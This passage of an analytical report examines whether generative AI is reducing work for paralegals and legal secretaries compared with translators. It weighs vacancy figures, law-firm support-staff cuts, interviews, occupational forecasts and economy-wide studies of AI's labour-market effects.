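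GenieAI also found that paralegal vacancies had fallen by about 21% in the latest year on Adzuna, Reed and LinkedIn. The agreement between the three sites makes this figure more trustworthy than the 61%, which comes from Adzuna alone. Legal secretary listings fell by 37% in the year and 41% since 2023. The company compared these falls with official data showing that all UK vacancies fell by 7.1% in a year.

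Other sources show larger falls in UK hiring generally.

| What fell | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Paralegal listings on Adzuna | August 2023 to mid-2026 | −61% |
| Legal secretary listings | 2023 to mid-2026 | −41% |
| All UK listings on the job site Jooble | Early 2023 to early 2025 | More than −40% |
| All UK online job postings | Spring 2022 to spring 2025 | −31% |
| UK manufacturing postings | June 2022 to mid-2026 | −58% |

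Jooble's total is in Workplace Journal's *Job postings fall by over 40% since 2023 following NIC rise*. The 31% is from the consultancy McKinsey, reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Already Showing Signs of Slashing UK Job Openings* (2025). McKinsey found the steepest falls in jobs exposed to AI. The manufacturing figure is from Fortune (2026). Nobody thinks chatbots have taken over factory work, so a fall of about 60% in an occupation can have other causes.

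The starting month may exaggerate the fall in paralegal listings. Jooble reports that UK vacancies on its site rose 225% from July to August 2023, a spike it has not seen since. If Adzuna's paralegal listings were also inflated that month, for example to 50% above their normal level, the fall from that normal level would be about 42%, not 61%.

Adzuna's total UK listings were up 0.5% on the year in May 2025, according to HRreview's *Entry-level jobs have declined since ChatGPT launch, data shows*, while Jooble's were falling by a quarter. So a general fall in listings explains less of the paralegal decline on Adzuna than Jooble's data suggest. But Adzuna found that entry-level listings fell by 32% between November 2022 and May 2025, and many paralegal jobs are entry-level. The best comparison for the paralegal decline would be all entry-level listings on Adzuna from August 2023 to mid-2026.

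The timing of the fall in paralegal listings doesn't fit the AI explanation very well. If listings fell by 61% in total and by 21% in the last year, they had already halved by mid-2025 (0.39 ÷ 0.79 = 0.49), so the decline slowed just as the tools improved and more firms bought them. Legal secretary listings fell by only about 6% up to mid-2025 and then by 37%. That fits the AI explanation better, but the steeper fall also followed a rise in employers' national insurance, a payroll tax.

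For the latest year, LinkedIn's data give a fairer benchmark than a count of all vacancies. UK hiring fell by 14% in the year to April 2026, with declines in 30 of 38 entry-level occupations, according to LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026). Hiring fell by 29% for accountants, 28% for graphic designers and 27% for software engineers, while sales and customer-facing jobs grew. Paralegal vacancies fell by 21%, more than hiring overall but less than in those three occupations. That is a fall of about 8% relative to LinkedIn's hiring figure (1 − 0.79 ÷ 0.86), or about 15% relative to the official 7.1% fall. An AI effect of that size is plausible.

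GenieAI also notes that the number of practising solicitors in England and Wales reached a record 176,440 in April 2026, up 3.1% in a year, and infers that the squeeze is on jobs below solicitor level. But this compares the number of people in one occupation with the number of advertisements for another. An occupation can grow while its advertisements fall, because most advertisements are for replacing people who leave. If 20 of a firm's 100 paralegals usually leave each year, but a weak job market reduces that to 12, the firm advertises 40% fewer jobs and still has 100 paralegals.

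US employment figures show nothing on this scale. If US employers had stopped filling 60% of the roughly 39,300 paralegal openings expected each year, the occupation would have shrunk by more than 23,000 jobs a year, or about 6%. Even the less favourable of the two surveys shows a fall of only 2,000 jobs between 2024 and 2025.

### Staff cuts at large firms

Several large law firms have announced cuts to "business services", their name for support staff. The US firm K&L Gates announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 10% of these staff (Winter, 2026, *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*). Its managing partner, Stacy Ackermann, said that a review lasting several months had aimed to "better align with how our business operates today". Her statement did not mention AI. Winter lists Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP among the firms that had already cut business services jobs.

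Other employers announced similar plans between July and November 2026, for a range of reasons.

| Employer | Announced in 2026 | Who is affected | Reported reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| K&L Gates | July | About 10% of business services staff | Review of the firm's structure |
| Gateley, UK | July | Back-office staff | Falling share price and rising borrowings |
| KPMG UK, accountants | July | 10% of support teams, about 200 people | Integration after a merger |
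| MinterEllison, Australia | September | Business operations staff | Review of the function |
| Disney's legal department | September | The department as a whole | Technology |
| CMS, UK offices | October | Business services staff | Redesign to put "tech-enabled" advice first |
| Weil, London | November | Business services staff | Wind-down |

Technology features most prominently in the cuts at Disney and CMS. The head of Disney's legal department told staff that it would become "much smaller", warned of hard choices and promoted a director to a new innovation role (Hargreaves, 2026, *Disney legal department to become 'much smaller' as memo cites tech transformation*). *CMS plans cuts to business services team across UK offices* (Peacock, 2026) describes a redesign of business services at CMS. Three months earlier, the firm had offered its junior lawyers and business services staff bonuses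 of up to £5,000 for using AI (Peacock, 2026, *CMS becomes latest firm to incentivise AI usage*). Some of the staff offered these bonuses may therefore lose their jobs in the redesign.

*Gateley set to cut support roles as firm begins consultation* (Cox, 2026) links the review to the firm's finances. Weil is helping its London support staff find new jobs as people leave ahead of the wind-down (Peacock, 2026, *Weil supports London business services staff with 'Project Dunkirk' rescue plan*). MinterEllison confirmed "a reduction in roles" after its review (Doraisamy, 2026, *MinterEllison reduces headcount in business ops function*).

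Most of these cuts probably fell on staff other than paralegals. Business services usually means finance, IT, human resources and marketing, and at some firms secretaries. Paralegals normally sit in the legal teams and bill clients for their time. K&L Gates used the vaguer phrase "allied professional workforce", which could include them. Firms also have a financial reason to cut staff who don't bill clients first, because dismissing a paralegal means losing the fees she earns.

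The law-firm cuts are also small relative to the number of people in these jobs. The US has about 549,000 paralegals and legal secretaries. If ten large firms each cut 100 of them, the total would fall by 0.2%, too little for any official survey to detect.

### Offshoring, mergers and stated reasons

A firm can shrink its back office without any new software. It can move its payroll team to a cheaper country, where people still do the work, or merge with another firm and combine their payroll systems and IT helpdesks. *KPMG UK to slash 200 back office roles* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a KPMG UK spokesperson attributed the cuts to combining its British and Swiss businesses, which merged in 2024. The article adds that professional firms are using both AI and offshoring to shrink support teams. A smaller team abroad with good software may replace a larger one in London.

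Employers' stated reasons are weak evidence in either direction. A law firm might credit technology for cuts it would have made anyway so that clients see it as modern, or it might leave AI out and cite its structure because it worries about morale or about clients asking for lower fees. K&L Gates's statement is compatible with AI having played a large part or none.

None of these counts, vacancy figures or announcements isolates AI's effect on paralegals. To do that, researchers would need a design like that of the freelance studies, such as comparing the ratio of paralegals to lawyers at firms that bought legal AI early and at similar firms that bought it later. They would also have to count new hires separately from existing staff and account for early buyers often being large, growing firms that would hire more paralegals anyway. Payroll records could support such a study, but national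 surveys are too small and too slow.

### What legal support staff say

People who work in legal support tend to be more optimistic than one would expect from the vacancy figures. The Daily Journal interviewed several for *AI reshapes legal support work, but paralegals see opportunity* (2026), before a conference of California legal professionals in May. Donna Day, president of the association of legal secretaries and paralegals that held the conference, said members had feared for their jobs when AI arrived but found that "that is not the case". Mark Griffin, a lawyer who once worked in a support role, said the tools were assisting support staff, "because a lot of them are already overworked".

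Griffin's argument is somewhat persuasive. If a paralegal has 50 hours of work for a 40-hour week, software that saves 10 of them ends the overtime and the backlog, and the firm still needs her full time. Jobs are at risk only once the savings exceed the backlog. The estimated time saved in legal jobs in the national survey is about 1.4 hours a week, which many firms could absorb in this way.

June Hunter, who works for DISCO, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, said that junior lawyers were the most affected by the disruption. She said firms fill the gap with AI and experienced support staff, who often train the new lawyers anyway. Hiring data partly fit her account, as US firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 new graduates in 2025, 7.5% fewer than the year before, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026). An experienced paralegal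 with good software could do part of a first-year lawyer's job at a lower billing rate, so AI might complement the paralegal while replacing the graduate.

Day and Hunter both have a stake in this question, since Day leads a membership organisation and Hunter teaches paralegals and works for a software company. They also mostly know people who still have jobs. National median pay for legal secretaries is lower after inflation than it was in 2020, although Hunter's remark that they "make a lot more money now" because so few are left may be true at the firms that still prize them.

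Several of them agree that the two support occupations are merging. Griffin sees firms looking for one person who can both handle court filings like a secretary and bill clients as a certified paralegal. He thinks law-firm economics drives this more than technology. A hybrid post can replace one paralegal and one secretary, or it can be a promotion for a secretary who gets certified. In the statistics, the promotion would show up as one fewer secretary and one more paralegal.

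The interviewees are also more hopeful about beginners than one would expect from the British figures. Day said firms need someone in the office to scan documents, accept packages and send mail because lawyers and staff often work from home, and that these employees can learn the work and move up. Newcomers would then start with physical tasks that AI can't do, rather than the drafting and research that used to train junior paralegals.

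### Legal engineers and other new jobs

AI has also created some jobs in and around law firms. The best known is the legal engineer, who turns the way lawyers do a task into a working AI system. *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) profiles Jana Elmore, who spent a decade as a litigator before joining the legal AI company Legora. She calls legal engineers translators between the technology and the profession. The job title has no settled definition, and law firms often prefer titles with "innovation" in them.

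Law firms are also hiring software staff. Cooley, a large US firm, was recruiting for 14 technology positions in September 2026 for its new AI subsidiary, and LawFuel names Covington & Burling, Cravath, Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins as others seeking such staff.

Very few people have moved into these jobs so far. In the first half of 2026, 46 lawyers left the 200 largest US firms for AI companies, and 15 of them became legal engineers, according to figures Krajelis quotes from the recruitment data company Firm Prospects. Employers want people with backgrounds in both law and engineering, and they value lawyers from top firms partly for their credibility with clients. A paralegal with an associate's degree would rarely qualify. The new work open to paralegals is more likely to be running AI tools inside their own firms, as the small firms that most want to train their paralegals in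 AI seem to expect. That may keep them employed, but it doesn't create additional jobs.

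## What the two cases suggest for other occupations

Translators have lost work and pay, while the number of US paralegals held up at least until 2025. Predictions about what AI will do to customer service agents, accountants or graphic designers therefore depend a lot on which group they are based on.

### First of many, or a special case

One view is that translators were just affected earlier than other occupations will be. Software became good at their main task around 2016, clients gradually learned to trust it, and freelancers lost contracts before many employees lost jobs. Other occupations would follow once AI could do their main task about as well. This view assumes that clients of those occupations will also accept unchecked work, or pay much less to have a person check it.

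The opposing view is that translation is unusually easy to automate. The source text contains nearly everything the software needs, so a client can paste it in and get a finished translation back. A lawyer who wants a memo, by contrast, has to explain the client's situation and what the other side has argued. LLMs are also closely related to translation software, since Google researchers first tested the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, on translation in 2017. This view assumes that most jobs will keep depending on information the software doesn't have. That assumption is weakening because newer legal products can read a firm's contracts, precedents and meeting records.

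Translation is not the only occupation that turned from growth to decline as generative AI spread. The labour economist Gad Levanon found several others, including art and design workers, customer service representatives and records clerks. Designers had no equivalent of Google Translate before image generators became widely available in 2022, so an occupation can lose jobs without first facing a decade of competition from software. But most highly exposed occupations aren't shrinking, as they should be by now if translators were the first of many. Levanon found that the number of lawyers and engineers was growing faster than before the pandemic.

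### Output that can be checked without the worker

Levanon explains this pattern by "codifiability", or how fully a job can be reduced to a process that someone can specify and verify. He argues that the number of tasks AI can do matters less than what is left for the worker. A records clerk would have little left to do, while a manager would still have to persuade people, make decisions and take responsibility for them. He counts translation as codifiable even though it takes skill, because clients can increasingly specify and judge the output without a translator.

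His figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers. He compared each occupation's growth with that of its industries, so that a job doesn't appear to be declining just because its industry is shrinking.

| Occupation | Growth a year, 2015–19 | Growth a year, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
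| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |

These rates are relative to the average job, so an occupation that stays the same size while others grow has a negative rate. This probably explains why Levanon lists translators among the declining occupations although the number employed by organisations stayed at about 53,000 between 2023 and 2025. He treats the decline as an upper bound because the survey misses translators who went freelance. That concern looks minor, since the number of self-employed interpreters and translators also fell.

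Codifiability is a good description of which jobs shrank, but it doesn't explain the difference between translators and paralegals very well. Many clients can't check a translation because they can't read the language, but a lawyer can check a paralegal's research memo and has to do so anyway. If ease of checking mattered most, paralegals should have lost work sooner than translators. The rest of paralegals' work, such as telephoning witnesses and handling exhibits, has more likely protected them so far, as Levanon also argues. He still expects pressure to reach them in the next few years.

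Like other explanations devised after the fact, the theory can also be made to fit almost any result. Secretaries are a standard example of a codifiable occupation, yet they are doing better than before. Levanon suggests that earlier software had already removed their routine tasks, but concedes he reached this explanation after seeing the numbers. Many companies also hired too many customer service and office staff in 2020–2022 and would have cut back even without AI. Levanon says his method can't tie the timing of the change to generative AI. It also covers only about 46% of employment, because it needs occupations spread across several industries.

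### Contracts, demand and time

Translators lose work faster partly because so many are freelancers, whose clients can stop sending jobs. A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) suggests that salaried jobs delay losses more than they prevent them. Firms in the model fill positions with either people or AI, in a labour market of about 300 people. When demand responded only modestly to price, about 22 fewer people had work, 13 because of reduced hiring and 9 because of layoffs. Most of the people whom firms dismissed found work again. A paralegal's employment contract would therefore protect her but not a graduate hoping to join the firm next year.

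In the same simulation, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points when the price elasticity of demand was 1.5, by 0.7 points when it was 4, and by 0.3 points when it was 8. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case, but with high elasticity, firms expanded enough to employ both people and AI. By contrast, in the simple arithmetic of post-editing, an elasticity of 1.5 was enough to increase translators' hours, because a person still handled every text. Demand has to be much more responsive to price to save jobs when AI can fill a whole position.

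Nobody has good estimates of these elasticities for translation or legal work. Growing numbers of lawyers and record employment in US legal services suggest that demand for legal work has so far been strong enough to absorb the time saved. But some of that demand would have come without AI, so the employment figures don't show how much demand responds to lower prices.

The most worrying explanation for paralegals is that AI has had less time to affect their jobs. Google switched to neural translation six years before ChatGPT appeared. The latest count of paralegals, from May 2025, came two and a half years after ChatGPT, which for translators corresponds to the spring of 2019. The OECD's study of job vacancies found roughly constant demand for language professionals from 2015 to 2019. Someone who looked only at hiring in 2019 could have concluded that translators were safe, although clients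 of one large freelance platform had already cut translation jobs by about 5%. The steady headcount of paralegals is therefore what we would expect whether they are safe or on the same path as translators.

The comparison is imperfect because paralegals do more than one thing and the big AI companies only released their legal products in 2026. The losses could therefore come later than the six-year gap implies, or sooner, since today's tools improve more quickly than translation software did.

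### Rules that require a human

Some rules keep a person involved however good the software gets. Most US states require certification for court interpreters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and a Wisconsin bill that would have let courts use machine interpreting has stalled. Federal health-care rules allow machine translation but require a qualified human translator to review it when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical.

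Rules that require a qualified person to do the work protect more of it than rules that require only a review. A court that needs a certified interpreter pays for the whole job, while a hospital that needs a reviewer pays only for post-editing. Most document translation has neither kind of rule, since translators generally need no licence. A company may, for example, publish a machine-translated manual without anyone's approval.

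Law has stricter rules, but they protect lawyers. In most cases, only licensed lawyers can represent clients in court, and professional rules make them responsible for supervising assistants who are not lawyers. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, said in 2024 that lawyers' supervisory duties extend to generative AI tools. A lawyer must therefore check a chatbot's draft much as they would a paralegal's. The rules help paralegals indirectly by keeping clients coming to law firms, but they don't require firms to employ paralegals.

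In many professions, assistants do much of the preparation and a licensed professional takes responsibility for the result. An auditor signs the accounts, for example, and a pharmacist answers for the prescription. The paralegals' experience over the next few years will be more relevant to those assistants than the translators', because translators usually sell directly to a client or agency and have no licensed professional above them.

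### What the economy-wide studies found

Economists have looked for AI's effects across the whole labour market, which should show whether other occupations have been affected as translators have. The largest US study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found no general fall in employment but a growing gap among young workers between occupations more and less exposed to AI. The researchers used ADP payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, using the GPT-4 ratings.

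Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left.

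This pattern could exist among paralegals without showing up in their headcount. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample. If the same were true of paralegals, a 19% loss in that age group would reduce total paralegal employment by less than 2%, which is smaller than the difference between the two official counts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they work through tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how much people handed over. Where AI mostly complemented people, workers over 40 gained slightly. Asking for a finished translation clearly hands over a task. Legal work probably involves more of a mix, such as asking for a summary and testing an argument.

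The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and there are substantial reasons for doubt. In their regressions, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduced that to 9 points, and further controls reduced it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A slump in graduate hiring for any reason would produce the same pattern. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for degrees removes some of the real effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of it had opened before ChatGPT's release.

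Payroll data exclude freelance translators, and this sample also excludes part-time employees. The study therefore provides little evidence about the group that lost most. Few of the firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees, so small law firms are scarce too.

Denmark provides the best data on who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including legal professionals but not translators. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no difference between users and non-users in earnings or hours trends, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less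 precise.

They also tested whether young workers fared worse where employers adopted chatbots. Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the young workers' gap, at least up to the end of 2024.

However, the design would miss most of what happened to translators. If an occupation's clients started using chatbots instead of hiring anyone, and workers who use AI and workers who don't both lost 10% of their income, comparing the two groups would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this problem and make the good point that their 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. But a small occupation could lose a lot of work without noticeably moving that share. The survey also went to people who still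 worked in these occupations in June 2024, so those who had already left appear only in the workplace records. And "legal professionals" in the international classification are mostly lawyers and judges, with paralegals in a separate group.

The most optimistic result is for the US. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compares occupations with above-median exposure to these models with a weighted mix of less exposed occupations that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. By August 2025, workers in the exposed occupations earned about $89 a week more than expected, in 2010 prices, and their unemployment rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher.

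Part of the earnings gain may be an artefact of how the household survey records high pay. The survey caps very high earnings to protect privacy. Until April 2024 it recorded anything above $2,884 a week, about $150,000 a year, as $2,884. After that it used the average of the top 3% of earners, which is higher. Well-paid occupations are more exposed to LLMs, so recorded earnings in exposed occupations would have jumped in 2024 even if nobody got a rise. The gap widened most in 2024 and 2025. The survey's earnings questions also leave out the self-employed, so lower rates for freelance translators wouldn't appear in the data.

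Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, question the starting date that nearly all these studies share. Using monthly unemployment insurance claims, they found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations, including legal ones, began rising in early 2022. It levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when it should have accelerated if AI were the cause. The rise tracked interest rates closely, and once the researchers allowed for that, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. The data group all legal occupations together, so they can't separate lawyers from paralegals, and they leave out most freelancers, who can't claim this insurance.

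| Study | Who it covers | Data up to | Main result | Translators and legal staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US full-time employees | June 2026 | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind | Pooled with other occupations, no freelancers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 11 exposed occupations in Denmark | December 2024 | No effect on pay or hours above 2% | Legal professionals, no translators |
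| Chen and colleagues | US household survey | August 2025 | Earnings up $89 a week, unemployment up 0.2 points | No separate result |
| Frank and colleagues | US unemployment claimants | October 2025 | Risk rose months before ChatGPT | Legal occupations as one group |

None of this contradicts the evidence from freelance platforms, where translators' losses began suddenly after ChatGPT's release and were largest in the languages AI handles best. Interest rates don't explain that pattern. Frank and colleagues' result is a better argument against blaming AI for weak law-firm hiring in 2022 and 2023.

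### How much the "no effect" results rule out

A study can find no effect because there is none or because its data are too noisy to detect one. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated which explanation applies to some well-known US studies. From late 2024 to mid-2026, workers spent 4% to 6% of their hours using generative AI and reported saving about 0.36 hours for every hour of use. If employers had turned all those savings into job cuts, employment would have fallen by about 0.36 for each unit of AI time. Meng and Chen's re-estimate of one leading comparison could rule out only responses larger than 0.39, so it could not rule out a fall of that size.

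Employers could therefore have turned every hour saved into lost employment, and the study would still have found no clear effect. This calculation depends on strong assumptions, such as the same response in every occupation, and the researchers made some of their choices after seeing the results. Still, it is hard to dispute that when people save about 2% of their time, even turning all of it into lost employment would be a small change compared with the labour market's normal fluctuations.

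Payroll totals by industry have the same limitation. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) found no significant difference in payroll between more and less exposed industries up to early 2026, but notes that slow adoption would look the same as no effect in such data. It predicts that any losses would show first in the hiring of beginners.

Evidence on beginners is mixed as well. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts research that found employment gains in exposed sectors with Tucker's finding of less early-career hiring. According to Meng and Chen, Tucker estimated a 12.4% fall in employment for 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to interest rates. They add that young workers in the same kinds of jobs had similar relative declines around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study in which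 advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022. If AI mainly replaced beginners, advertisements for junior posts should have fallen faster.

### Whether exposure has predicted losses

Exposure scores have been poor predictors of job losses so far. Levanon compared two leading scores with employment growth across 29 groups of white-collar occupations. If the scores predicted displacement, their correlation with growth should be clearly negative, but it was +0.05 for Eloundou and colleagues' score and +0.28 for an older index. In a panel of countries, *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) likewise found that employment grew faster in more exposed occupational groups, though it used only nine broad groups.

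Data on what people do with AI may predict job losses better than estimates of what AI could do. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) covers 364 mainly cognitive US occupations. Those with one standard deviation more AI use had a 2.6% larger fall in employment between 2022 and 2025, and the share of tasks that AI could do had no further predictive value once use was taken into account. Occupations that combined heavy AI use with a lot of "execution", roughly producing work rather than judging it, did 11.5% worse than those with little of either. According to the paper, the link could run the other way, because an employer that has cut staff may give the remaining workers AI to help them cope.

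Both occupations fit that pattern reasonably well. Translators scored highest both on what AI could do and on what people used it for, and they lost work. Paralegals scored above average on the first measure and very low on Microsoft's version of the second, and their numbers held steady. Legal secretaries had a perfect score in GPT-4's most generous ratings, yet the long decline in their numbers stopped. A high exposure score for another occupation is a reason to check whether clients and employers are already using AI for the work, but it isn't a forecast of job losses.

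### Official forecasts and their record

In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 68,200 interpreters and translators and expected 80,300 by 2026, a rise of 18%, according to Slator. That was more than twice the 7% it expected for all occupations. By 2025 there were 73,900, about 5,200 fewer than if the number had risen steadily toward the forecast. Total US employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, so the Bureau overestimated job growth for translators even though it underestimated job growth overall.

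The breakdown by employer doesn't support blaming the whole shortfall on machine translation. Schools, which mostly employ interpreters, went from 23% of the jobs in 2016 to 15% in 2025, a fall of about 4,600 jobs. The number of self-employed people rose from about 15,000 to 20,700 over the same period, even after the drop since 2023. This rise doesn't show that freelancers were doing well, because the count doesn't measure lost hours, but it does make the missed forecast weaker evidence of displacement than it looks.

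Forecasts for paralegals, such as the one for 2016–26, have erred in the other direction. For 2019–29 the Bureau expected growth of 10%, according to Athens Technical College. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) then cut its forecast to growth of 1.2% for 2023–33, from 366,200 jobs to 370,500, explaining that AI could reduce the time lawyers and paralegals spend reviewing documents. The forecast for 2024–34 was 0%, or 600 extra jobs. But by 2024 the occupation had already passed the level expected for 2033. Even without the doubtful jump in 2025, the forecasters had allowed for an effect that hadn't yet appeared.

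The newest projections are cautious for both groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of interpreters and translators to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, to 75,400. The previous year's forecast was also for 2% growth, but from a higher starting number, to 76,600 by 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*. Expected openings fell from 6,900 a year to 6,000. The Bureau expects legal occupations as a whole to grow at about the average rate of 3%, but lawyers dominate that group, and the Bureau has been more optimistic about them than about paralegals.

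The Bureau attributes growth to demand for sign language interpreters and a more diverse population, which both apply mainly to interpreting. It also says that computers "cannot yet produce work comparable to what human translators do in most cases", which is hard to reconcile with the machines' results in the 2024 WMT contest. Employment of translators could fall sharply even if the combined occupation grew by the forecast 2%.

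The method limits what these forecasts can show. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau explains that it projects past relationships forward, so "the future is assumed to behave comparably to the past". It also assumes full employment in the final year, so the model cannot project mass unemployment caused by AI. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would rise and the projected number of jobs would stay the same. The Bureau could allow for larger productivity gains in some industries than in others, but says it has no data on which to base them.

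Occupations more exposed to AI have only slightly lower projected employment growth. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) found that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed had a projected growth rate for 2024–34 about 0.7 percentage points lower, or about 0.4 points lower after adjusting for who uses AI platforms.

The assumption of steady progress already looks wrong. Frank and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI models can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. That length roughly triples in a year at the slower rate and grows sixteenfold at the faster one. The measurements come mostly from software tasks, so they don't show how well AI can prepare a case file, and employers can't reorganise law offices as fast as the software improves. The Bureau argues, with some support from history, that occupations change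 gradually even when technology changes quickly. But it also says that if technology advanced much faster than in the past, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Its projection of no change for paralegals is therefore best read as what would happen if AI progressed at the old pace.
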